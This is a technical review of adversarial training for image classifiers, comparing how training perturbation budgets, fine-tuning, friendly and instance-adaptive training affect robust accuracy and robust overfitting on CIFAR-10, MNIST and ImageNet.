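If a network has specialised in its training budget, its error might stay low up to that budget and then climb abruptly. Risse and colleagues saw a hint of this on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the networks had a training budget of 0.1. Both error curves changed slope at about 0.1. Risse and colleagues offer one possible explanation, that training may have moved the decision boundaries to just outside the budget. This would lower the reported error but give little protection against a slightly stronger attacker.

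In other MNIST results, robust accuracy drops sharply just above the training budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020), a network trained at 0.3 had 91% robust accuracy at 0.3 and 15% at 0.4.

Risse and colleagues report no change in the slope of error against perturbation size on CIFAR-10. They trained a network with margin regularisation and adversarial training at a budget of 2/255. Its error rose by 7 points per 1/255 between 1/255 and 4/255, and by about 5 between 4/255 and 8/255. But a small change in slope could easily go unnoticed with only three measurements.

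Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) used a finer grid of budgets in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a separate ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at each budget from 1/255 to 12/255, in steps of 1/255, then attacked each network with 20-step PGD at several test budgets. The table shows accuracy for four of the networks, with both training and test budgets in units of 1/255.

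| Training budget | Unaltered | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.79% | 77.85% | 56.39% | 35.31% | 19.37% | 9.63% | 4.28% |
| 4 | 88.09% | 79.08% | 65.46% | 50.31% | 36.20% | 24.41% | 15.48% |
| 8 | 84.63% | 76.69% | 68.50% | 58.60% | 48.77% | 39.64% | 31.17% |
| 12 | 83.50% | 71.01% | 65.20% | 58.97% | 52.53% | 45.67% | 39.27% |

The network trained at 8/255 loses between 8 and 10 points of accuracy with each additional 2/255 of perturbation across the whole range. It loses 9.8 points just below the training budget and 9.1 just above it, so accuracy does not drop abruptly when the perturbation exceeds the budget.

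The network trained at 2/255 is more like the MNIST networks, losing 10.9 points up to its training budget and 21.5 over the next 2/255. Specialisation could cause this, but if the smallest harmful perturbations cluster around some typical size, the curve will be S-shaped and steepest near that size whatever the training budget. The curve for the network trained at 4/255 steepens only slightly at its training budget, from 13.6 points to 15.2. At 8/255, the budget most researchers use, robustness on CIFAR-10 test images therefore declines gradually, with no distinct change in the curve at that budget.

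Even when accuracy falls gradually beyond the training budget, it eventually becomes very low. The CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* had 53% accuracy at 8/255, 18% at 16/255 and 1% at 32/255.

### Separating the harder attack from the training budget

When the attack grows from 8/255 to 12/255, the accuracy of the ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 falls by 17.60 points, from 48.77% to 31.17%. The network trained at 12/255 reaches 39.27% under the larger attack, so matching the training budget to the attack recovers 8.10 of those points and leaves a gap of 9.50 to the first network's accuracy at 8/255.

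Those 8.10 points are not all due to specialisation in 8/255, because the network trained at 12/255 is also better at 8/255, by 3.76 points (52.53% against 48.77%). It is simply a more robust network at both budgets. Only the remaining 4.34 points are specific to the larger attack. The drop therefore has three parts:

- 9.50 points separate the accuracy of the 8/255 network at 8/255 from that of the 12/255 network at 12/255.
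- 3.76 points reflect a general advantage of the larger training budget, already visible at 8/255.
- 4.34 points reflect an additional advantage that appears only at 12/255.

The first two parts add up to 13.26 points, which is what the 12/255 network loses between the two test budgets. By this measure, about three quarters of the drop comes from the harder task and one quarter from training at the smaller budget.

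Sridhar and colleagues repeated the grid with a 28-layer Wide ResNet and found a similar split. Accuracy fell 17.79 points, from 53.72% to 35.93%, for the network trained at 8/255, and 12.58 points, from 54.67% to 42.09%, for the one trained at 12/255. The drop was therefore 5.21 points smaller for the network trained at 12/255, a reduction of a little under a third.

The training budget matters more when both budgets are small. When the test perturbation grows from 4/255 to 8/255, the ResNet-18 trained at 4/255 loses 29.26 points and the one trained at 8/255 loses 19.73, a difference of 9.53 points. A rule of thumb based on one pair of budgets will therefore not apply to another.

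### Why the best training budget exceeds the test budget

In the grid of Sridhar and colleagues, the network that did best at a given test budget had nearly always been trained with a larger one. For ResNet-18, at test budgets of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 (in units of 1/255), the best training budgets were 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9. The researchers call training with a larger budget "overdesigning" and recommend raising the training budget until error on held-out images starts to rise.

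The exact optimal training budget matters little, because accuracy changes slowly around it. For a test budget of 6/255, the paper gives the best training budget as 11/255 in its main text and 9/255 in its appendix, but accuracy is highest at 10/255 in its full table. At that test budget, the networks trained at 9/255 to 12/255 scored within half a percentage point of one another, about the sampling error of a test on 10,000 images. At a test budget of 8/255, the best ResNet-18 was trained at 12/255, the largest budget tried, so the true optimum may be higher. The Wide ResNet's best accuracy at the same test budget was 55.81%, after training at 10/255, and training at 12/255 lowered it to 54.67%.

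Two opposing effects can explain the pattern. A network is more robust on its training images than on new ones. If it resists perturbations up to 8/255 around a training image, it may resist only 6/255 around a similar test image, so a larger training budget provides a reserve. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this for a training loss computed under the worst shift of the whole data distribution, with an allowance for sampling error. With high probability, the expected loss on new data under attacks of size ε is no higher than this training loss at a slightly larger budget, ε + σ. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the expected loss, so it is consistent with overdesigning but does not determine how large the reserve should be.

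The opposing effect is that training at a larger budget usually lowers natural accuracy. An unaltered image that the network gets wrong counts as an error at every test budget. When the test budget is small, this loss outweighs the gain in robustness. At 2/255, the ResNet-18 trained at 12/255 scored 71.01%, 8 points below the one trained at 4/255.

Sridhar and colleagues found it surprising that the largest training budget was not best everywhere, because their networks had similar natural accuracies of around 85%. The natural accuracy of 83.50% for the network trained at 12/255 looks doubtful, because accuracy supposedly drops by 12.5 points, to 71.01%, at a perturbation of 2/255 and then by only about 6 points for each further 2/255. The natural accuracy may come from a different checkpoint. When Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with plain PGD at 6, 8, 10 and 12/255, natural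 accuracy fell steadily, from 87.46% to 84.80%, 82.32% and 79.55%. Given such a decline, one would expect an intermediate budget to work best.

A moderately larger training budget also helps under AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues tested their fully trained networks at 8/255 and measured accuracies of 41.62% after training at 8/255, 43.17% after 10/255 and 44.48% after 12/255. But in *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018), which compared training budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12/255 at a test budget of 8/255, the networks trained at 4/255 did best, averaged over three runs. That method perturbs the labels as well as the images, and its tests predate AutoAttack, so the result may not apply to PGD training. The budget can also be too large in PGD training. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022), a network trained at 16/255 had an AutoAttack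 accuracy of 46.21% at 8/255, compared with 48.58% for one trained at 8/255.

### What larger budgets can show about robust overfitting

A large drop in accuracy beyond the training budget is not a sign of robust overfitting. Sridhar and colleagues list epoch 76 of 200 as the best checkpoint for ResNet-18, one epoch after the first learning-rate cut, so their grid appears to describe early-stopped networks. Those networks had little time to overfit after the cut, yet the one trained at 8/255 still lost 17.60 points when the perturbation grew from 8/255 to 12/255.

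Reducing robust overfitting can even make the drop bigger. Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They attacked two differently augmented copies of each image and added a penalty that grows as the network's predictions on the attacked copies diverge. They combined this penalty with plain PGD training, TRADES and MART, a variant that puts more emphasis on misclassified images. The table shows accuracy under 100-step PGD at the end of training. The last column is the best-to-last drop at 8/255.

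| Training | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Best-to-last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 65.93% | 44.86% | 19.23% | 7.81 |
| Plain PGD training with penalty | 73.74% | 56.38% | 23.47% | 1.01 |
| TRADES | 68.30% | 50.83% | 24.17% | 3.02 |
| TRADES with penalty | 70.33% | 54.89% | 26.52% | 0.09 |
| MART | 67.76% | 50.91% | 23.36% | 3.83 |
| MART with penalty | 72.67% | 59.52% | 30.31% | 0.95 |

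In plain PGD training, the penalty almost removed the late decline and improved accuracy at all three budgets. Yet the drop in accuracy from 8/255 to 16/255 grew from 25.6 to 32.9 points, because accuracy rose more at 8/255 than at 16/255. Using the size of that drop to diagnose overfitting would therefore wrongly identify the network trained with the penalty as the more overfitted one.

The penalty helped most at 8/255 with all three training losses. For plain training, the gain was 11.5 points at 8/255, 7.8 at 4/255 and 4.2 at 16/255. This pattern fits the idea that robust overfitting is most harmful at the training budget and that the penalty prevents it. But the penalty came with stronger augmentation and also raised peak robust accuracy, so the gains do not measure prevented overfitting alone. Gains in percentage points also tend to be smaller when most images are misclassified anyway,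 as they are at 16/255. Results from the best checkpoints would help separate these effects, but Tack and colleagues report them only at 8/255.

The direct test is to compare the best and last checkpoints, on both training and test images, at every budget. No known published experiment does all of this, and the closest ones each lack an essential part. Liu and colleagues report best and last accuracies for plain PGD training at four budgets. Accuracy fell from best to last by 6.1 points at 6/255 and by 7.6 to 7.9 points at 8, 10 and 12/255, but they attacked each network only at its own training budget. When they varied the test budget separately, they used fully trained networks and never went above the training budget.

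*MultiRobustBench* (2023) evaluated networks trained against perturbations limited by LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. After about 100 epochs, further training made these networks less robust to LPIPS attacks, while their robustness to most other kinds of attack was generally highest at the last epoch. Late training therefore mainly reduced robustness to the kind of attack used in training. It is unknown whether it also mainly reduces robustness at the perturbation size used in training. The result may not carry over to size, because different kinds of attack are largely separate, whereas every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 12/255.

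An experiment to find out would need little beyond ordinary adversarial training:

1. Train a network at 8/255 for the full 200 epochs and save every checkpoint. Choose the best one once, by its accuracy at 8/255 on held-out images.
2. Take 10,000 training images, without augmentation, and the 10,000 test images.
3. Attack the best and last checkpoints on both sets of images at budgets of 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16/255. This gives 36 accuracies.
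4. Repeat everything with other random seeds, and with a second network trained at 12/255.

Choosing a new "best" checkpoint for each test budget would spoil the comparison, because the curve would then describe several networks at once.

The most informative result would be the drop in accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last on test images attacked with budgets above 8/255. Suppose accuracy falls from 52% to 44% at 8/255. If it also falls from 33% to 27% at 12/255, late training has made the network less robust in general. If it stays at 33% at 12/255, the damage is confined to images that the best checkpoint classifies correctly under attack at 8/255 but not at 12/255. Both outcomes are possible because the budgets are nested, which requires only that accuracy at 12/255 be no higher than at 8/255.

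Measuring accuracy on the training images at perturbations above the training budget would test whether the network memorises them only up to that budget. The last checkpoint might classify 90% of them correctly at 8/255 and far fewer at 10/255. If accuracy dropped this sharply on training images but declined smoothly on test images, memorisation would be tied to the budget, and this would not be visible in the published test curves. If accuracy on training images instead declined slowly past 8/255, memorisation would extend beyond the budget. The second network, trained at 12/255, tests whether the sharp drop moves with the training budget.

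### Attack settings at larger budgets

An attack that works at 8/255 may be too weak at 16/255 if its settings stay the same, and the network will then appear more robust than it is. Ten steps of 2/255 add up to 20/255, which is enough to cross the whole permitted interval at 8/255, where it is 16/255 wide. At 16/255 the interval is 32/255 wide, so an attack that starts near one edge can't reach the other.

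The remedy is to scale the step size with the budget. Sridhar and colleagues set the step to a quarter of the budget, which gives the usual step of 2/255 at a budget of 8/255, and 3/255 at 12/255. Tack and colleagues divided twice the budget by the number of steps, so that their 100 steps could just cross the allowed interval at any budget. Another safeguard is to count an image as broken at 12/255 if any attack has broken it at 8/255. Without this rule, a weak attack can make accuracy appear to rise with the budget.

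Masked gradients, which give an attack no useful direction even though harmful perturbations exist, are harder to detect. AutoAttack would expose the problem at 8/255, but many tests at other budgets rely on PGD alone. In the table from Tack and colleagues, for example, MART with the penalty scored 59.52% at 8/255 under 100-step PGD but 48.91% under AutoAttack. Its score of 30.31% at 16/255, the highest in the table at that budget, was measured only with PGD and might be considerably lower under a stronger attack. For plain training, the penalty added 8.1 points at 8/255 under AutoAttack, compared with 11.5 under PGD, which also weakens the apparent peak in the gains at that budget.

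### Perturbations that change the true class

Robust accuracy is meaningful only if an attacked image still fits its original label. A large enough perturbation can turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 5. A network that still classifies the image as a 3 is then wrong, but the usual measure counts it as robust.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the true class of an image x as

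$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

where O gives the label that people would assign, y is the original label and ⊥ stands for an image that people cannot classify. If the training budget is above ε*(x), the training objective asks the network to ignore a real change of class. If it is below, some harmless perturbations remain outside it, because many perturbations larger than ε*(x) leave the class as it was. No single budget avoids both problems when pixel distance and human perception disagree.

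They showed that this happens on MNIST at budgets in common use. An automated method found the closest training image of another class, after small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the budget. One of the researchers also edited images by hand under the same limits. Forty people then classified the results, and an image's class counted as changed if at least 70% of them chose the same new label. At a budget of 0.3, the automated method changed the class of 21% of the images and hand editing changed 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

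Even a network with a mathematical guarantee did poorly on these images. It was guaranteed to give the original label to at least 87% of test images under any perturbation up to 0.4. On 100 automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. An ordinary network without adversarial training did better than the robust ones. Among the images whose class had changed at 0.3, it matched people's labels on 33%, while a network trained with PGD at 0.3 matched them on none.

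Distances within a dataset can overstate the largest safe test budget. Risse and colleagues found that the smallest distance between images of different classes in their MNIST sample was 0.88, and concluded that robustness at 0.3 was a reasonable goal. The human study contradicts this conclusion, because the dataset lacks the ambiguous digits that lie between two classes. For CIFAR-10, Risse and colleagues report a smallest distance of 0.27, or about 69/255, and the safe limit is probably far lower there too. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10 and those of 32/255 could turn one class into another.

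Researchers disagree about whether smaller perturbations change an image's class. Addepalli and colleagues consider CIFAR-10 perturbations of 8/255 imperceptible. In their view, some perturbations of 16/255 change the class and others do not, while those of 32/255 change it in many cases. But Bartoldson and colleagues found images that no longer fit their labels even at 8/255. The choice of network may explain much of the disagreement, because perturbations computed against a robust network tend to look like the class it wrongly predicts, and Bartoldson and colleagues attacked the most robust network then available.

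Gradient attacks at 16/255 can change an image's true class, so Addepalli and colleagues measure robustness at that budget with gradient-free attacks, which tend to preserve it. Their PGD network trained at 8/255 scored 15.77% at 16/255 under a gradient attack and 26.47% under Square Attack. The gap arises partly because Square Attack is weaker and partly because the gradient attack changes the true class of some images. These two figures alone don't show how much each contributes.

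The comparison of best and last checkpoints faces the same difficulty. Attacks on the more robust checkpoint may more often change the image's true class, which would understate its accuracy at 16/255 more and make the drop from best to last look too small. Showing people a sample of the successful attacks on each checkpoint would reveal the size of this bias. The curve could end where *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) sets its largest test budget, which is the smallest budget at which the attacked images confuse people or even a network trained for that budget falls below 25% accuracy. The PGD network that Addepalli and colleagues trained at 16/255 scored 26.73% there under the gradient attack, so on CIFAR-10 the accuracy criterion alone would end the curve only a little beyond 16/255.

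## Experiments that change the training budget

The training budget affects both failures. A network trained at a small budget hardly overfits its training images, while one trained at a large budget is usually more robust to large perturbations. Both choices have drawbacks, which several groups have tried to reduce by varying the budget during training or from image to image.

### Robust overfitting at different budgets

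Yu, Han and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10/255 and tested each network at its own budget throughout training. Robust test accuracy declined markedly late in training at the large budgets but not at the small ones. The same pattern appeared with other datasets, architectures and norms. Similarly, in 2025 Wei and colleagues tried budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255 and found that the decline was slight at 2/255 and grew with the budget. The network's reliance on features shared between classes was about the same at the best and last checkpoints at 2/255, but differed between them at 8/255.

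In the runs of Wei and colleagues and of Wang, Li and colleagues, the best-to-last drop shrinks again once the budget exceeds about 10/255. The smaller drops need not mean milder overfitting, because the best robust accuracy also falls as the budget grows. In Wei and colleagues' runs, the drop was 11% of the best robust accuracy at 8/255, 12% at 12/255 and 10% at 16/255.

These experiments change the training and test budgets together, so they can't show whether a network trained at 2/255 keeps its accuracy at 2/255 but loses some at 8/255 as training continues. Even so, a small training budget is a poor remedy for overfitting. In the grid of Sridhar and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained at 2/255 was about 30 points less accurate at 8/255 than one trained at 8/255, a difference several times the usual loss from robust overfitting.

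### Raising the budget

Training slightly above the test budget improves robust accuracy a little. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet with plain PGD and tested it at 8/255 with a combination of strong attacks. Robust accuracy was 50.80% after training at 8/255, 51.65% after 8.8/255 and 51.81% after 9.6/255. The first figure is the mean of ten runs, while each of the others comes from the better of two runs, chosen using held-out images. The ten runs had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so this selection explains little of the one-point gain.

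With half a million extra unlabelled images, the gain shrank to 0.36 points. TRADES did not improve in the same way. Gowal and colleagues suggest this may be because its loss already balances natural against robust accuracy.

Doubling the budget has much larger effects. Addepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 16/255 using plain PGD, TRADES, and TRADES plus adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). They used early stopping, so the late decline hardly affects the comparison. The table gives accuracy under GAMA, a 100-step gradient attack whose results at 8/255 are within about half a point of AutoAttack's.

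| Method | Training budget | Natural | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 8/255 | 81.12% | 49.03% | 30.84% | 15.77% |
| Plain PGD | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.66% | 36.95% | 26.73% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.63% | 33.32% | 19.27% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.64% | 20.24% | 10.10% |
| TRADES with AWP | 8/255 | 80.47% | 50.06% | 33.47% | 19.66% |
| TRADES with AWP | 16/255 | 71.63% | 40.85% | 27.06% | 15.92% |

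In plain PGD training, the larger budget raises robust accuracy at 16/255 by 11 points and lowers natural accuracy by 16 points. The drop in robust accuracy from 8/255 to 16/255 shrinks from 33.3 points to 19.9, but the network still misclassifies almost three quarters of the test images at its training budget.

Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of natural accuracy to conflicting labels. At a budget of 16/255, an attack can make an image of a frog look partly like a deer, but the image is still labelled "frog" in training. A network that fits these labels well will also misclassify some unaltered images of deer as frogs.

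Conflicting labels do not explain why TRADES became less robust at every test budget, including the one used in training. An ablation of Addepalli and colleagues' method, which builds on TRADES with AWP, suggests a different cause. With their main additions removed and the budget fixed at 16/255, the network had 71.64% natural accuracy, almost the same as TRADES with AWP in the table. But its robust accuracy was 47.59% at 8/255 and 25.91% at 16/255, seven and ten points higher than that of TRADES with AWP.

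The labels conflict equally in both networks, so the cause must be among their other differences. One is the training attack, which in TRADES maximises the change in the network's output and in the modified version maximises cross-entropy. Addepalli and colleagues consider the second attack stronger. The two versions also differ in the weight-perturbation step and probably in the strength of the penalty, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the attack. It does suggest that much of TRADES's failure at 16/255 is avoidable.

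### Fine-tuning from a smaller budget

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban treat the difficulty of training at large budgets as an optimisation problem. When they trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on CIFAR-10 at a large budget, even the loss on attacked training images stayed high. Changing the architecture, optimiser or learning rate did not help much.

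They solved this by training at 8/255 first and then continuing for five epochs at the larger budget. The table shows accuracy under 200-step PGD.

| Training | Natural | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Fine-tuning at 16/255 nearly doubled accuracy at that budget and slightly improved it at 8/255, but lowered natural accuracy by 12 points. Fine-tuning at 32/255 made the network unfit for ordinary use and achieved only 16% accuracy at that budget, six points better than guessing.

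To see why the starting weights matter, the researchers calculated the training loss along a straight line between the initial and final weights of their MNIST networks. From random weights, the loss was convex along this line at small budgets but not at large ones, so gradient descent may have trouble reaching the good weights. From weights already robust to a smaller budget, the loss was close to convex. A single line covers little of such a high-dimensional space, so this result illustrates their explanation more than it tests it. Training from random weights also does not always fail, as the PGD network of Addepalli and colleagues at 16/255 shows.

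Shaeiri and colleagues also tried raising the budget gradually from zero. This worked well on MNIST, where the network reached 91% accuracy at a budget of 0.4. On CIFAR-10 they tried several linear and exponential schedules, but the networks either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted.

Their MNIST experiments also show that a weak attack can greatly overstate robustness at large budgets. A network fine-tuned at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image grey, had an implausible 80% accuracy under the PGD attack used in training. An attack with 1,000 smaller steps reduced this to 30%, and following the gradient itself, rather than only its sign, reduced it to between 14% and 20%. The network fine-tuned at 0.4 withstood the same attacks.

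### Stopping the attack early

Friendly adversarial training keeps one nominal budget but often uses only part of it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argue that full-strength PGD pushes many images so far across the decision boundary that they mix with images of another class, and the network can't fit both. They illustrated this with a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. In one of its later layers, the natural images of the two classes formed separate groups. The groups overlapped heavily after a full PGD attack, but only a little if the attack stopped as soon as it succeeded.

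Their training attack works as follows:

1. Start from the unaltered image and check the network's prediction.
2. While the prediction is correct, take another PGD step and check again.
3. Once the prediction is wrong, take τ more steps and stop.
4. Stop after ten steps in any case.

A τ of 10 gives ordinary PGD. Smaller values give higher natural accuracy, and in the experiments robust accuracy levelled off at a τ of about 2.

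With a budget of 16/255 and a step size of a tenth of that, each step moves a pixel value by at most 1.6/255. If the network makes its first mistake after four steps and τ is 0, no pixel value has moved by more than 6.4/255. With τ = 1 the limit is 8/255. Only images that the network still classifies correctly near the end of the attack can be perturbed by the full budget, so friendly training at 16/255 is less demanding than plain PGD training at the same budget. As the network becomes more robust, attacks need more steps to succeed, so training gets harder even without a schedule.

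Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks at budgets from 0.03 to 0.15 (about 8/255 to 38/255) and tested them at 8/255. With plain PGD training, robust accuracy rose slightly as the training budget grew, then fell sharply beyond about 15/255. With friendly training at τ = 3, the fall began at about 23/255.

On a 32-layer Wide ResNet, raising the training budget of friendly training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered natural accuracy from 89.34% to 87.00%. Accuracy at a test budget of 8/255 rose, but the size of the gain depended considerably on the attack. It was 3.7 points under 20-step PGD but only 1.8 points under C&W, a gradient attack that uses a different loss. For friendly training combined with TRADES, the gain was 1.1 points under PGD and less than 0.1 points under C&W.

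### A separate budget for each image

Early stopping tailors the perturbation to each image as a side effect. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, did this explicitly by storing a separate budget for each training image. They argue that a budget of 8/255 is too large for an ambiguous image of a bird that a small change turns into a deer, and smaller than it needs to be for an image that is clearly a deer.

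After ten warm-up epochs at a fixed budget, the method repeats these steps in every epoch:

1. Attack the image at its stored budget plus a small amount γ. If the network still classifies it correctly, the larger budget becomes the candidate.
2. Otherwise, attack at the stored budget. If the network is correct, the stored budget is the candidate. If not, the candidate is the stored budget minus γ.
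3. Move the stored budget a fraction β of the way towards the candidate.
4. Train on an attack of that size, or on the unaltered image if the network gets even that wrong.

For example, with a stored budget of 8/255, γ = 2/255 and β = 0.1, one successful defence at 10/255 raises the budget to 8.2/255. The warm-up is necessary because an untrained network misclassifies almost every attacked image, which would quickly shrink all the budgets. The search adds one or two attacks per image to the one that training already needs.

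On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 87.26% natural accuracy, compared with 83.20% for one trained at a fixed 8/255. Under 1,000-step PGD at 8/255, its accuracy was 41.16%, compared with 42.36% for the fixed-budget model. On a Wide ResNet, natural accuracy rose by 4.5 points. Robust accuracy rose by 1.7 points under direct attack but fell by 4.6 points under attacks computed on a separately trained copy.

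Results on ImageNet cover more test budgets. The baseline here is a ResNet-50 trained at a fixed 16/255.

| Training | Natural | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
| Budget per image | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |

Individual budgets improve accuracy against small perturbations, but the curves cross between 8/255 and 12/255, and at the largest perturbation individual budgets lower accuracy by 13 points. Two deeper networks showed the same pattern. The accuracies are high for ImageNet because each attack had to produce one randomly chosen wrong class out of 1,000, which is much harder than causing any error.

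One weakness of the method is that it treats every successful attack as evidence that the budget is too large. An attack may also succeed because the network has not yet learned to resist it, and a smaller budget then removes the stronger attacks it could have learned from. The images that ended up with small budgets did tend to look ambiguous to people, so the method gives small budgets to at least some of the right images. But the loss at 16/255 suggests that it also makes the budget too small for others.

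Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, work with the margin instead, the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify an image:

$$d_\theta(x,y) = \min \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \text{ is misclassified}$$

Their objective enlarges the margins of correctly classified images up to a cap and applies an ordinary classification loss J to the rest:

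$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i\ \text{correct}} \max\{0,\; d_{\max} - d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\} \;+\; \beta \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} J_\theta(x_j,y_j)$$

With a cap of 12/255, an image with a margin of 5/255 contributes to the first sum, but one with a margin of 13/255 does not. The margin is hard to optimise directly because its definition depends on the weights. Ding and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, lowering the loss at the smallest successful perturbation increases the margin. They approximate that perturbation by running PGD at an initial budget and then searching along the resulting direction for the point where the prediction changes. The network trains on the image at that point.

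According to this analysis, adversarial training with a fixed budget ε raises a lower bound on an image's margin if ε is smaller than the margin. If ε is larger, it raises an upper bound, which can increase without changing the margin. By this account, a fixed budget works worst for the images closest to the boundary. Ding and colleagues report that their method has higher average accuracy than fixed-budget training over a range of test budgets. Their method still requires choosing a cap, though they found the results insensitive to it.

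Individual budgets might also reduce robust overfitting, because they weaken the attack on hard images, which networks tend to memorise, and strengthen it on easy ones. In experiments by Yu, Shi and colleagues, this change reduced the late decline. Balaji and colleagues did not test whether individual budgets reduce robust overfitting, because their comparisons cover natural images, two kinds of attack and image corruptions, but not the best-to-last drop. In 2025, Wei and colleagues proposed setting budgets for images or classes according to the features that classes share.

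### Oracle-aligned training

Addepalli and colleagues keep the large budget and change what the network has to answer. They call the label that a person would give an image the oracle's label, and their method tries to follow it when an attack alters the image's apparent class. For a maximum budget of 16/255, it works as follows:

1. For the first quarter of training, the budget is 4/255. It then rises steadily to 16/255 by the last epoch.
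2. Up to 12/255, the network trains with a variant of TRADES and AWP.
3. Above 12/255, training alternates between two kinds of update.
4. In one, a gradient attack produces an image that may resemble another class, and the network learns a softened target.
5. In the other, the attack incurs a penalty for changing the image's appearance, as measured by LPIPS, and the network has to answer as it does for the unaltered image.

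The softened target is a weighted average of the network's predictions for the unaltered image and for a strongly attacked version. The weight on the unaltered image's prediction falls from 1 to 0.8. Suppose the network gives the unaltered frog image a probability of 0.90 for frog and 0.02 for deer, and gives the attacked version 0.20 for frog and 0.70 for deer. With a weight of 0.8, the target is 0.76 for frog and about 0.16 for deer, so the network can assign some probability to deer. The method uses the network's predictions in place of a person's judgement, which is reasonable only once the network is fairly robust, because attacks on weaker networks rarely look like the wrong class.

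The size of perturbation needed to change an image's class seems to depend on the image's contrast. In examples from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, low-contrast images changed class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones. When Addepalli and colleagues sorted the test images by contrast, their method's advantage over AWP was largest on the high-contrast images, where large perturbations are least likely to change the class.

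### What the alternatives cost

Addepalli and colleagues also tested fine-tuning and friendly training, so the methods can be compared on the same kind of network under the same attacks. All rows below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column uses Square Attack, which tends to preserve an image's true class.

| Training | Natural | 8/255, GAMA | 16/255, GAMA | 16/255, Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
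| Plain PGD at 8/255 | 81.12% | 49.03% | 15.77% | 26.47% |
| Plain PGD at 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.66% | 26.73% | 32.25% |
| Fine-tuning from 8/255 to 16/255 | 72.04% | 49.24% | 23.01% | 30.21% |
| Friendly training at 16/255 | 75.27% | 47.68% | 22.93% | 29.47% |
| Oracle-aligned, fixed budget and no alignment | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% | 31.75% |
| Oracle-aligned, rising budget and no alignment | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% | 32.01% |
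| Oracle-aligned, complete | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% | 31.16% |

Fine-tuning falls between the two plain networks in natural accuracy and in accuracy at 16/255, as one might expect if five epochs only partly adapt the network to the larger budget. However, it loses no accuracy at 8/255, which makes it better than a simple compromise. Friendly training reaches about the same accuracy at 16/255 with three more points of natural accuracy, but loses 1.6 points at 8/255. It also needs fewer gradient computations than plain PGD training, whereas fine-tuning adds five epochs.

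In oracle-aligned training, the rising budget helps accuracy more than the alignment does. Replacing a fixed budget of 16/255 with the rising schedule adds 5.5 points of natural accuracy and 2.9 points at 8/255, but lowers accuracy at 16/255 under GAMA by one point. The alignment adds 3.1 and 0.9 points and lowers accuracy at 16/255 by 2.2. Attacks that change the true class could explain the second drop, but accuracy under Square Attack also fell, by 0.85 points, and its standard deviation over three runs was only 0.14. The alignment therefore seems to reduce genuine robustness slightly as well.

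The schedule worked, whereas the attempts of Shaeiri and colleagues on CIFAR-10 failed. AWP, which suppresses overfitting, may explain the difference. Starting at 4/255 is not the main reason, since Addepalli and colleagues lost only 0.6 points at 8/255 when they raised the budget from the start of training. With the complete method, the last epoch was consistently the best for ResNet-18, so a large training budget does not always lead to a late decline. AWP, weight averaging and a smooth learning-rate schedule could all have contributed to that result.

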